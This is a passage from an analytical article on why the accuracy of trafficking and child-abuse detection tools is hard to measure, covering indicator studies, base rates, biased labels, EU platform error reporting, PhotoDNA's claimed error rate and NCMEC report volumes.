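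The trafficking adverts came from the few regions whose police had shared cases, while the random ones came from everywhere, so a classifier could score well by learning the names of cities in those regions. The source website was also a clue, as 52% of the trafficking adverts came from Backpage, compared with 45% of the others. Advertisers also reuse text and pictures, and some groups of related adverts are much larger than others, so a classifier may memorise a phrase that one advertiser repeated hundreds of times.

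A test on new adverts does not reveal these problems if researchers gather the adverts in the same way as the training data, because the same shortcuts still work. Hundman and colleagues tested their system on a separate set gathered by a similar procedure and scored it by AUC. Their training data contained 320,957 trafficking adverts and 280,094 others, so more than half were trafficking adverts, a far higher share than in the real market.

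They set out a plan to correct the biases:

- Draw more random adverts, chosen so that the innocent group matches the trafficking group in location, website and the size of its clusters of related adverts.
- Delete place names from the text, although this requires software that finds nearly all of them.
- Group adverts that probably share an author, and keep copies of the same text from appearing on both sides.
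- Prefer simple models, in which a person can see which words raise the score, to deep neural networks.

They had used a statistical test to show that the source website, which should be irrelevant, differed between the two groups. They suggest using the same kind of test to check whether a correction has worked.

This plan can remove biases that somebody has thought of, but not the bias in the trafficking cases, which all came from traffickers whom police had noticed. If other traffickers advertise differently, their adverts are either missing from the training data or in the "innocent" group, and the classifier learns to ignore them.

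Hundman and colleagues accept that only a real investigation can confirm or refute a risk score, and that reading the advert cannot. The police officers they worked with asked for specific clues rather than a single score, so the team began adding indicators to its search system, including movement between cities and several women in one advert. Neither of these did well when other researchers tested them on investigated cases.

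### Testing the indicators on real cases

*Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022) started from case files instead of adverts. Researchers at the Justice Research and Statistics Association, now the Justice Information Resource Network, read closed files from police and prosecutors in California, Georgia, Nebraska and Texas. They classified each case as trafficking, not trafficking or unknown, based on whether the facts met the federal definition, whatever the charges had been. They then collected the adverts connected to each case, kept up to 30 per case so that a few large networks would not dominate, and coded by hand which indicators each advert contained.

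They added a second set, made up of massage adverts from New Mexico, New York and Oregon. They had no case files for these adverts and relied on another researcher's records of what prosecutors had charged.

The published descriptions of the study give different numbers, but both sets fit the same data. The report gives 1,586 adverts from 318 cases in seven states and says the team tested 27 indicators. The journal article, Lugo-Graulich, Meyer and colleagues (2024), *Improving Sex Trafficking Victim Identification*, gives 1,263 adverts from four states and more than 250 indicators. The article's total excludes 323 massage adverts that the report counts, and the report explains that the team coded over 250 separate features before merging them into groups. The main statistical analysis covered only 853 adverts from 75 cases, because the team left out unknown cases and adverts with missing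 information.

Four indicators predicted trafficking: an obscured phone number, a description of the person's ethnicity, language suggesting youth, and assurances of trustworthiness such as "100% independent" or "photos 100% me". An advertiser can obscure a phone number by spelling out digits or putting emojis between them, which makes the number harder for software to collect.

The table shows these four indicators and three popular ones that failed. The adjusted odds ratio comes from the study's regression and shows how the odds of trafficking change when an indicator is present and the others stay the same. The likelihood ratio is the first column of percentages divided by the second, and the last column applies it to an assumed base rate of 1%.

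| Indicator | Share of trafficking adverts | Share of non-trafficking adverts | Adjusted odds ratio | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 12.7 | 5.5 | 5.3% |
| Ethnicity described | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.9% |
| Language suggesting youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 5.8 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Assurances of trustworthiness | 25.9% | 18.5% | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
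| Stated age under 23 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 0.5 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Movement between places | 34.3% | 61.1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Young-looking photo | 8.9% | 26.3% | not estimated | 0.3 | 0.3% |

Many investigators believe that traffickers move victims from city to city to isolate them, so they look for phrases such as "new in town" or "leaving soon". In this sample, such language was much more common in adverts unconnected to trafficking. Sex workers in the study's focus groups helped explain results like this by pointing out that independent workers also travel, and use phrases such as "new" or "limited time" to increase demand.

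The stated age misled investigators for a similar reason. Trafficking victims were on average 2.7 years younger than their adverts claimed, while other sex workers were almost a year older than theirs, because adults understated their ages and those advertising minors overstated them. The stated age may still help a little when an officer is looking only for children, since 73% of adverts for minors gave an age under 23, compared with 49% of adverts for adults. An obscured phone number, the strongest indicator in the study, is less useful for finding children because it appeared in 11% of adverts for minors and 24% of adverts for adults.

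The result for photographs deserves more suspicion than it has received. Investigators told the researchers that a young-looking face was one of the first things they looked for. *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, presents the result as a correction to that habit. But the team had photographs for only 19 non-trafficking adverts, and five of those showed someone who looked young. Police habits could also have produced the pattern. If officers pick adverts for stings because the person looks young, many of the non-trafficking cases in their files will involve young-looking people.

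The two publications also give conflicting results on tattoos, which some investigators check for a pimp's brand. According to the journal article's abstract, visible tattoos were more common in adverts unconnected to trafficking. In the report, they appear in 24% of trafficking adverts with photographs and in none of the 19 others.

An indicator that works in one part of the market may fail in another. Among the massage adverts, 9% of those connected to trafficking had an obscured phone number, compared with 10% of the rest. Lugo-Graulich suggests that massage businesses present themselves as legitimate, so they have no reason to hide their number.

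### What a twelvefold indicator is worth

According to the National Institute of Justice, obscuring the phone number in an advert "increased the likelihood of trafficking by almost 12 times". If 1% of all adverts involve trafficking, the odds for any one advert are 1 to 99. An obscured number raises them to about 12 to 99, a probability of about 11%, so about eight out of nine adverts flagged for this reason would be flagged wrongly. An officer could easily misread the Institute's figure to mean that such an advert probably involves trafficking.

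Even 11% is too high, because that calculation treats the twelvefold figure as a likelihood ratio. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds for adverts with an obscured number to the odds for otherwise similar adverts without one. The likelihood ratio from the raw shares is 5.5, which lowers the probability to about 5%.

The indicator looks far better within the study because the researchers took the adverts from police files. Excluding the unknown cases, about 98% of the adverts with an obscured number belonged to trafficking cases, but so did 90% of all the adverts. Lugo-Graulich acknowledges that innocent adverts almost certainly make up a far smaller share of the sample than of the adverts on escort sites.

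The estimate is also imprecise. The 3.7% in the table amounts to four adverts. The standard error in the report implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 2 to 79, so the indicator could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

The regression left out the 191 adverts from unknown cases. About 22% of them had an obscured number, much the same as the trafficking adverts. The likelihood ratio would stay at about 5.6 if all the unknown cases were really trafficking, but it would fall to about 1.4 if they were all innocent, and an officer would then learn almost nothing from the indicator. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between, but the files do not contain enough evidence to say where.

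Combining indicators has limited benefit. If the four successful indicators were independent of each other, an advert with all of them would have a likelihood ratio of about 29, which would raise the probability of trafficking from a base rate of 1% to about 22%. Under the same assumption, fewer than one in a hundred trafficking adverts would contain all four.

The labels also apply to whole cases rather than to individual people. In one case in the report, a trafficking victim and two sex workers who were not trafficked all worked for the same man. The researchers found 46 adverts and could not tell which were for the victim. The victim had also worked independently for about nine months before she returned to him. Labelling all 46 adverts "trafficking" is probably wrong for some of them, and any dataset that labels adverts by phone number has the same problem.

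The study still has merit because it compared trafficking adverts with adverts known to be innocent, which earlier work had rarely done, and found little support for several of investigators' habits. In the study's *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, Lugo-Graulich and Meyer (2021) report that trafficking survivors insist nobody should use indicators alone to conclude that a person is a victim. The National Institute of Justice agrees that adverts are not sufficient evidence by themselves, and reports that the researchers want the study repeated with a larger dataset.

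Some details in the guide may still mislead the officers it is meant for. It says an advert offering round-the-clock availability is "10% less likely" to represent trafficking. In the regression, this language reduces the odds of trafficking by more than 90%. An officer who trusts the guide would treat the phrase as almost neutral, although it counted strongly against trafficking in this sample.

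Sex workers in the focus groups feared that police would use the findings to target people who work by choice. Brown conducted 21 interviews with sex workers, academics and members of rights groups about AI-based policing, and participants raised similar concerns.

### Using adverts to follow a lead

Adverts are much more useful when police already have a reason to look for a particular person. In one of Lugo-Graulich's case studies, hotel staff suspected someone was trafficking a guest, and police found her during a sting at the hotel. Police identified further victims through adverts the trafficker posted from one of his email accounts. They also followed him on Snapchat and searched Backpage for adverts in each place his posts showed. In a second case, a relative reported a missing girl. In a third, officers interviewed a woman in jail because they suspected she was a victim, then obtained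 the adverts from Backpage and gathered hotel receipts to link the trafficker to the events.

These investigations began with a tip, a missing-person report or an interview, not with a suspicious phrase in an advert. That lead had already made trafficking far more likely than it would be for a random advert, and the adverts then gave officers places, dates and phone numbers to check. Matching a known trafficker's phone number also differs from spotting a word that traffickers supposedly favour. It resembles hash matching, which looks for copies of something already verified, although a phone number can change hands or be shared by several people.

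Police also search adverts without a tip, typically by posing as customers and answering those that stand out. These stings sometimes find victims, and they were the most common approach among the study's cases in California and Texas. But the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs says that they have typically uncovered few victims for the number of adverts searched, and that some agencies have stopped using them. One investigator told Lugo-Graulich's team that adverts contained "no obvious indicators" of whether the work was coerced.

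More recently, researchers have tried to make leads easier to follow. Kjellgren (2023) interviewed trafficking detectives and service providers, and used the interviews to develop a method for finding networks in a large collection of escort adverts. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses authorship attribution, which compares writing style and images to find adverts that probably come from the same person or group. Its dataset, MATCHED, contains 27,619 texts and 55,115 images from Backpage.

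Linking adverts by author is easier than judging whether they involve trafficking. Other evidence, such as a shared phone number, can help to show whether two adverts have the same author, while coercion leaves no such trace. Links can also lead investigators from one known victim's adverts to others in the same operation. They can mislead, however, because sex workers copy each other's adverts, and friends who work together for safety may share a style, a photographer and a phone. The software might correctly find that one person wrote 40 adverts, but that alone would not suggest that the person is a trafficker. The number of names in a network is also a poor guide to the number of victims. In the missing-girl case, 288 adverts used 13 phone numbers and at least 50 names, but police identified only two victims.

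In *Between Opportunities, Anti-Trafficking, and Techno-Solutionist Pushes*, Buonaguidi (2025) asks whether indicators of trafficking can be found in these adverts, which are crucial to sex workers' professional lives. The evidence so far suggests that they can't be identified well enough in a stranger's advert, read in isolation, to justify action against anyone. They can often be found when police can tie the advert to a known suspect or victim.

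Police use commercial tools both to look for known people and to recognise trafficking, which makes the tools' record hard to assess. Spotlight, from the nonprofit Thorn, and Traffic Jam, from Marinus Analytics, where Tong's co-author Cara Jones worked, let police search large archives of adverts. Investigators in Lugo-Graulich's study described running information about a suspect or victim through scrapers like Spotlight to find out where that person was and had been. Such a search can succeed even if the software cannot recognise trafficking.

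Rescue figures rarely reflect this distinction. Hundman and colleagues report that more than 200 law enforcement agencies used DIG, a search system from Memex. They credit DIG and other Memex tools with at least three prosecutions in a year and the rescue of more than 25 victims. One man in San Francisco was sentenced to 97 years to life, and the district attorney's office there publicly acknowledged the tools' contribution.

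The tools no doubt helped in these cases. But the team was still building its trafficking indicators into DIG when it reported these results, so much of the help probably came from the search function. Hundman and colleagues also do not say how many of the victims police would have found without the tools. Nor do they define "rescued", and someone whom police remove from a hotel room may see herself as rescued, arrested or both.

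The same questions apply to any rescue total for Spotlight or Traffic Jam. To calculate a tool's precision from it, a reader would also need to know how many people officers contacted because of the tool and how many of those people were not victims. Hundman and colleagues give neither number.

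## How can errors be counted when the truth is unknown?

The software records every flag, but to count errors, somebody has to find out what really happened in each case. Companies and police usually do this for only a small and unrepresentative part of the data, so many published error rates measure something else, such as how often moderators disagreed with the software or users won appeals.

### Cases that nobody checks

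Suppose a website carries 100,000 adverts, 100 of which involve trafficking. Its software flags 190 adverts, and investigators establish that 90 of them involve trafficking. They can calculate a precision of 47%, but they can't calculate the sensitivity, because they don't know about the ten trafficking adverts that the software missed. If they count every unflagged advert as innocent, the software will appear to have caught every trafficking advert, and it would appear to have done so even if it had caught only 30 of the 100.

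Medical researchers call this verification bias. It also distorts estimates of how common a crime is. Microsoft identified one item in 370,000 as abuse material in 2024, but that rate is closer to a minimum than to the true base rate, because hash matching cannot find new images.

Counting unchecked cases as innocent can also make a good system look bad. Suppose a developer labels the same 100,000 adverts innocent before anyone has investigated them, then tests a new detector on them. If the detector correctly flags 90 of the trafficking adverts and wrongly flags ten others, it will appear to have made 100 false flags, ten times the true number.

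### Test sets with too many real cases

A test set with too many real cases makes a detector look more precise than it will be in use, as in the case-control studies of self-harm. *Prevalence Determines Precision* measures how much this can overstate precision, using financial markets instead of crime. It tested software that scanned share-index prices for sudden moves that might mark a major American economic announcement, and used official records to check which flags were right.

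The share of the same software's flags that were wrong differed widely across three sets of dates. On 140 dates when the central bank made a statement, none of the flags were wrong. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had a jobs report, 9% were wrong. On 1,569 mid-month business days, about 10% of which had an inflation report, 82% were wrong.

The software's false positive rate was about 36%, which is very poor, but testing on the central bank dates could not reveal this because all of those dates had announcements. A developer who averaged the precision from the first two tests would have expected 95.5% precision on the mid-month days. The actual precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% calculated using Bayes' rule.

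### How a few wrong labels swamp the real cases

Suppose experts now read all 100,000 adverts on the website. They recognise all 100 trafficking adverts but mislabel 2% of the innocent ones, or 1,998 adverts. About 95% of the 2,098 "trafficking" labels are then wrong. Overlooking trafficking adverts would affect the accuracy of the labels much less. If the experts missed half of them, only about 0.05% of the "innocent" labels would be wrong.

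Labels like these can make an inaccurate detector score higher than a perfect one. A perfect detector would flag the 100 trafficking adverts and nothing else, but its sensitivity measured against the experts' labels would be less than 5%. A detector that copied the experts' labels, mistakes included, would score 100% for both sensitivity and precision, although 95% of its flags would be wrong.

For half of the "trafficking" labels to be right, the experts could mislabel only about one innocent advert in 1,000. If two experts had to agree, and made their mistakes independently, only about 40 wrong labels would remain, and 71% of the "trafficking" labels would be right. But experts with similar training tend to misread the same adverts, and the annotators who labelled trafficking adverts for Tong and colleagues disagreed about 17% of them. The same calculation applies when researchers label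 an AI model's answers as deceptive.

The experts could instead read only the most suspicious adverts. If 80 of the 1,000 highest-scoring adverts involve trafficking, the same 2% error rate produces about 18 wrong "trafficking" labels, and 81% of the "trafficking" labels are right. But nobody then checks the other 99,000 adverts, which include 20 real cases.

### The European Commission's error table

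Companies that scan private messages in the EU must publish the number and ratio of their errors. The European Commission collected these figures in its November 2025 report, and the table below combines them with the Commission's figures on appeals.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | How the company calculated it | Appeals, 2024 | Restored after appeal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
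| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all flags (hash matching only) | 216 | 19 accounts |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored, divided by all items acted on | about 76,900 | about 1,800 items |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, divided by all flags | 31 | 0 accounts |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account actions reversed, divided by appeals | 1 | not given |
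| Microsoft | none | none | Data insufficient | 0 | not applicable |

Yubo's error rate of 13% is about 100 times Meta's 0.12%, but the companies counted different kinds of mistakes, so the rates don't show whose software is worse. Yubo counted mistakes that its moderators caught before acting, which may have harmed very few people. Meta counted mistakes that it reversed only after people had lost content or faced action against their account.

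Meta's method would give the other companies very different error rates. Yubo reinstated none of its 4,484 cases in 2024, so its error rate would be 0% instead of 13%. For 2023 it would be about 0.6% instead of 20%. Google's rate would rise to about 3.8%, seven times its published rate, because it reinstated 19 accounts in a year when it reported 503 for abuse material. The Google comparison is rough because the Commission does not give the number of accounts Google suspended.

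The companies' software also does different jobs. Google and Meta gave rates for matching known images, which is much easier than recognising grooming. The Commission describes Yubo's rate as covering both new abuse material and grooming, but it seems to cover grooming alone. Yubo's own report for 2023, *CSAM EU Reporting obligations*, gives the 20% only for the grooming tool and a separate accuracy figure of 90% for the software that looks for nudity.

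Yubo also warned that a 2023 change to its policy on child enticement could affect the rate until moderators had mastered the new rules. Some of the improvement from 20% to 13% may therefore reflect changes in moderators' decisions rather than in the software. A moderator's decision to take no action also does not show that a conversation was innocent.

LinkedIn's 0% is zero reversals divided by zero appeals, which is undefined. The company found two illegal images in 2023 and one in 2024. Microsoft's answer was more useful because the company admitted that it could not calculate a rate. Microsoft also disclosed that it had reversed decisions about 34 items without any user appealing, so a count of successful appeals would not have included them.

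None of these calculations includes missed cases, the share of innocent users flagged, or what police found when they followed up the reports. The Commission issued a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the companies did not use it for that year's figures, arguing that it had arrived too late.

### Why appeals miss errors

Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) reports an "overturn rate" of 0.12%. Users appealed about 5% of Meta's actions in 2024 and won 2.3% of those appeals. "Overturn rate" is a fair description of the figure, but the Commission lists it as an error ratio, which is misleading.

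If the other 1.4 million actions were wrong as often as the challenged ones, Meta would have made about 35,000 errors instead of 1,800. The true number could be lower, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. It could also be higher, because some innocent people may be too frightened or ashamed to dispute an accusation about child abuse, and because those who do appeal have to persuade the company that made the decision.

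Meta could settle much of this by publishing the results of its audits. Its reviewers check daily samples of the images that its software detects, which should give a direct estimate of precision, but the report doesn't include the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram, across all content rules, was wrong. Hash matching for abuse images is probably far more accurate than that average. Even a careful estimate can go out of date quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the company's false positives in late 2025.

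The success rate of appeals is also hard to interpret. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested. Meta's rate for child abuse material was much lower, at 2.3%. This may mean that its original decisions were better, or that reviewers are reluctant to restore anything that software has matched to child abuse.

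An independent reviewer could help tell these explanations apart, but users have limited access to one. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under EU law to settle disputes with platforms, cannot accept cases about child abuse material. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about accounts suspended for other reasons. The centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could review.

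Across all types of dispute, the centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions after seeing the content and upheld 1,193. It decided another 7,378 in the user's favour by default because the platform sent nothing. The platforms were wrong in 59% of the cases where the centre saw the content. With the default cases included, the figure would be 17% if the platforms were right in all of them and 88% if they were wrong in all of them. None of these figures is the platforms' overall error rate, because people bring only decisions they object to.

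### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

The Commission's conclusions give an error rate of 1 in 50 billion "for some tools". This is the PhotoDNA estimate, which comes from testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped to develop the tool. *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019) gives an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but does not describe any test.

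Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace the figure of one error in 50 billion images to requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The figure was the maximum rate at which the future technology could misclassify images. When an interviewer read out these requirements in SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), Farid agreed that they had been "set up to fail". PhotoDNA may have met the target anyway, but published evidence is scarce. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* notes that users of the tool carried out most evaluations and did not publish them.

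Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested a leaked copy of PhotoDNA on about 198,000 distinct photographs of celebrities' faces. They found one pair of different photographs with nearly the same fingerprint at a strict setting, and 32 pairs at a looser one. The strict setting also missed 24% of the near-identical images it should have matched. They conclude that PhotoDNA misses its accuracy targets by a wide margin.

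Whether PhotoDNA met its 2008 accuracy requirement in this test depends on whether errors are counted per comparison or per picture. The 198,000 photographs form about 20 billion pairs, so one false match is a rate of about 1 in 20 billion comparisons, close to the famous figure of 1 in 50 billion. But a company compares each picture with a whole list of fingerprints. If the list has a million entries, the same rate produces a false match for about one picture in 20,000. The 2008 requirement applied to each picture, so with a list of that size PhotoDNA's error rate would be about 2.5 million times too high.

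It matters a great deal whether the rate is per comparison or per picture. If it is 1 in 50 billion comparisons, and the list has a million entries, Microsoft's scanning in 2024 would have produced about 190,000 chance errors instead of 0.2. Microsoft identified only about 26,000 items as abuse material, so the higher total is implausible unless reviewers rejected most of the matches. Celebrity portraits also look more alike than ordinary pictures do, and a single matching pair is very little evidence, so the true rate for everyday images remains unknown.

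Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also cite Meta's 0.12% as a false positive rate in line with their own estimates. The figures aren't comparable, because Meta's is a share of the images it had acted on, while theirs are shares of all the images in the set.

### Checking cases that the system did not flag

The most direct way to find missed cases is to check a random sample of what the system did not flag. On the website with 100,000 adverts, ten missed trafficking adverts are hidden among 99,810 unflagged ones. If investigators check 1,000 of these at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. If they find none, they may conclude that the software catches everything. If they find one and scale up, they will estimate that the software missed about 100 adverts and has a sensitivity of 47%, when its true sensitivity is 90%. They would have to check about 30,000 adverts to find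 three missed cases on average.

Investigators can do better by taking more of the sample from adverts that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be more common. They then weight each case to correct for the uneven sampling. If they check half of the adverts in the high-scoring group, each trafficking advert they find there counts as two. Cases with very low scores remain hard to find and may belong to the offenders who are best at appearing innocent.

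Random checks also intrude on privacy, because somebody has to read the messages of people with no evidence against them. The checks work only if the person doing them can find out the truth, and someone reading an escort advert usually cannot.

### Learning from confirmed cases alone

Police often have a few confirmed cases and many adverts that nobody has investigated. In 2008 the computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed how to learn from such data without assuming that the unlabelled adverts are innocent. Researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled data.

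The developer first trains a classifier to distinguish the confirmed cases from everything else. Its score for an advert estimates the probability that the advert is a confirmed case. For that to be true, the advert must involve trafficking and somebody must have confirmed it, so:

score = probability of trafficking × c

Here c is the share of real cases that somebody has confirmed. If police have confirmed 40 of the 100 trafficking adverts on the website, c is 0.4. An advert with a score of 0.2 then has a 50% chance of involving trafficking, because 0.2 divided by 0.4 is 0.5.

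The police do not know c, since they do not know that there are 100 real cases. Elkan and Noto recommend estimating c by averaging the scores of confirmed cases. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that this assumes the features of a confirmed case leave no doubt that it is real, which may be false. Suppose the confirmed adverts look so ordinary that only 5% of similar adverts involve trafficking. The confirmed adverts' average score would be about 0.02 instead of 0.4, and the police would estimate that the site had 2,000 trafficking adverts instead of 100.

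The method also assumes that the confirmed cases are a random sample of the real ones. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) sets out this condition formally. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) object that people often label the easiest or most obvious cases. Suppose 50 of the trafficking adverts are obvious and 50 are well disguised, and police have confirmed 40 obvious ones and two disguised ones. Even with an ideal classifier, Elkan and Noto's method would estimate only about 55 trafficking adverts.

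Bekker and colleagues propose that training account for how people choose which cases to label. They found that this improved classifiers even when they did not know exactly how people had chosen. The method still cannot reveal a type of offender whom police have never caught.

### Correcting a count of real cases

Sometimes an agency only needs to know how many real cases there are, for example to decide how many investigators to hire. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978. Write q for the share of all cases that the system flags, and b, s and f for the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate as before. The flags consist of true and false ones, so q = b × s + (1 − b) × f. Solving for the base rate gives:

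b = (q − f) / (s − f)

Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 1,089 of the website's 100,000 adverts, or 1.089%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 89% gives the correct base rate of 0.1%.

But most of those flags are false, so a small mistake about the false positive rate makes the estimate badly wrong. If the agency assumed a rate of 1% but the true rate were 1.1%, it would estimate 212 trafficking adverts instead of 100. If the true rate were 0.9%, it would estimate minus 12. The formula also cannot show which flags are wrong.

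### How many innocent cases a test needs

A detector can have a false positive rate above zero even if it raises no false flags in a test on innocent cases. If the rate is f, the chance of no false flags in n independent innocent cases is (1 − f)^n, which falls below 5% once f is larger than about 3/n. A developer who sees no false flags can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 1,000 innocent cases without a false flag, for example, the rate could be as high as 0.3%.

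In the city of a million, where one person in 10,000 is an offender, software with a sensitivity of 90% needs a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be right. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 33,000 verified innocent cases without a false flag to show that the software meets this rate. If the test produces one false flag, the number rises to about 53,000. For 90% of flags to be right, the developer would need about 300,000 cases with no false flags.

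The developer can run the detector on a random sample of ordinary cases and investigate only the ones it flags. Nearly all the unflagged cases are innocent, so counting them all as innocent barely changes the result. The flagged cases need investigation because a random sample of 33,000 would include about three real cases of wrongdoing. If the developer counted those as false flags, even a perfect detector would fail the test.

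The sample also has to resemble the cases the system will be used on, and the cases must be independent. If 300 people wrote the 33,000 messages in a test, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases would. Even the largest companies would struggle to find enough data to confirm extremely low error rates. Confirming a rate of 1 in 50 billion pictures would take 150 billion innocent pictures without one false match, or more than 15 years of Microsoft's scanning at its 2024 volume.

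## What happens when companies report every suspicion?

Under American law, a company can be fined for not reporting child sexual abuse material it knows is on its service, but it usually pays nothing for reporting a legal photograph, because the law protects it from most lawsuits over its reports. A cautious company therefore reports whenever it is in doubt, and leaves the police and NCMEC, the American clearing house for these reports, to work out which ones matter.

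### What the clearing house receives

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the clearing house received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them. Just over 300 companies sent the rest, and five of those companies sent more than three quarters of the total. About 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States.

Many reports contain the same images or videos. Of the 29.4 million images companies attached, 48% were unique, as were 28% of the 26.3 million videos. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over the past 20 years.

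NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company gives the police enough to act on, usually the user's details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little information, or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to about 23.3 million, more than the total of 21.3 million reports, possibly because NCMEC can send one referral to several countries, so neither count can be used to calculate a share of the total. NCMEC also escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

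More than 10% of the companies' reports, over two million, did not contain enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place. American federal agencies can still see these reports, but NCMEC cannot send them to a local police force. NCMEC named 12 companies that left out this information in more than half their reports, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Grindr, X.AI and Zoom.

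Amazon AI Services alone sent more than 1.1 million reports after detecting possible abuse images in datasets for training AI models. None of these reports included actionable information about an offender or victim. A company that finds an illegal image in a training dataset should remove it, but it may have no user to name, which leaves the police with nobody to investigate. If none of these reports gave a location, they made up about half of the reports that NCMEC could not link to a location.

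Amazon's reports also distort the trend. Reports involving generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, but most of the increase came from Amazon checking its own data, so it doesn't show a 22-fold increase in AI-related abuse. About 182,000 of the 2025 reports, an eighth of the total, involved offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it.

### How much of the rise in trafficking reports is real?

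Until 2024, American companies had to report abuse images but could choose whether to report child sex trafficking or online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child to commit a sexual offence. The REPORT Act of 2024 required them to report all three and raised the fines for not reporting. In 2025, the first full year under the Act, trafficking reports rose by 323% and enticement reports rose by 158% to 1.4 million.

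NCMEC attributes the trafficking figures directly to the Act, and says they are starting to give "a more realistic reflection" of how many children traffickers sell online. The attribution to the Act is plausible. A rise of 323% means about 4.2 times as many reports, and the duty to report could produce that without any increase in crime if companies went from reporting 24% of their suspicions to reporting all of them.

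The second claim depends on how many of the new reports are correct, and nobody has published that figure. The new reports should lead police to victims about as often as the old ones did if companies had been holding back strong cases, and less often if they had been holding back weak ones. NCMEC could test this by comparing the outcomes of reports made before and after the Act, preferably from companies that reported trafficking in both periods.

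These reports may be more reliable than flags on escort adverts. NCMEC describes buyers who approach children directly and offer to pay them for sex, sometimes repeatedly. Such a message is strong evidence of a crime in itself, unlike an advert with an obscured phone number.

Companies may also have moved reports between categories. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) puts the worldwide total for 2024 at 19.85 million reports. The 2025 total was 7% higher, but only about 2% higher without Amazon's training data. Enticement reports grew by roughly 860,000 in 2025, so reports of other kinds, again without Amazon's data, must have fallen by about half a million. Some of the new enticement reports may describe conversations that companies would previously have reported for the images in them.

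However, reports can rise this fast without a new law. NCMEC's reports of grooming in the EU rose 320%, from 7,691 in 2022 to 32,303 in 2023, before the REPORT Act existed. They more than tripled again in 2024. More grooming, better detection software or a few companies starting to scan could each explain these increases.

Totals can also fall for mundane reasons. Reports about EU users of chat, messaging and email services fell 59%, from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. Abuse is very unlikely to have fallen that quickly. NCMEC attributes a similar worldwide drop partly to companies that introduced end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from reading users' messages, and stopped looking for abuse. The duty to report probably explains much of the rise in trafficking reports, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate its share.

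### What the police do with the reports

Few countries publish enough data to trace a report from the company to the police. Denmark and Germany come closest, although they count different things. The Danish figures come from the Commission. The German figures for relevant tips come from a document published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, and a joint release by the German authorities (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

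| Country and year | Reports received | What the police counted | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2022 | 7,556 | 2,474 cases opened | 33% |
| Denmark, 2023 | 9,938 | 2,278 cases opened | 23% |
| Denmark, 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 cases opened | 19% |
| Germany, 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 criminally relevant | 50% |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 criminally relevant | 52% |

The Danish police received 44% more reports in 2024 than in 2022 but opened 15% fewer cases. Reports that didn't lead to a case weren't necessarily wrong. Several reports can concern one user, some lack the details to identify anybody, and a force with a fixed number of officers can open only so many cases. Finding out how many of the reports without a case concerned a real offence would require properly investigating a sample of them.

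Other countries' totals are even harder to compare. Latvia told the European Commission that it had 30 reports in 2024, while NCMEC lists 6,618 for the country. Latvia counts only reports that led to criminal proceedings, and says that only some of the reports point to an offence connected with Latvia. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than incomplete national data, which the Commission takes such gaps to indicate. Belgium began counting only "actionable" reports in 2024 and recorded 4,284, against NCMEC's 26,752.

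The volume also causes delays. In 2023 the Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports that they had not prioritised. Some dated from 2018, so a child who was still being abused could have waited about five years for the police to act on a report. Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) say that NCMEC's tips to them rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024. Heise online reported that the number of reports is already overwhelming BKA officers.

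### Why "not criminally relevant" is not a machine error

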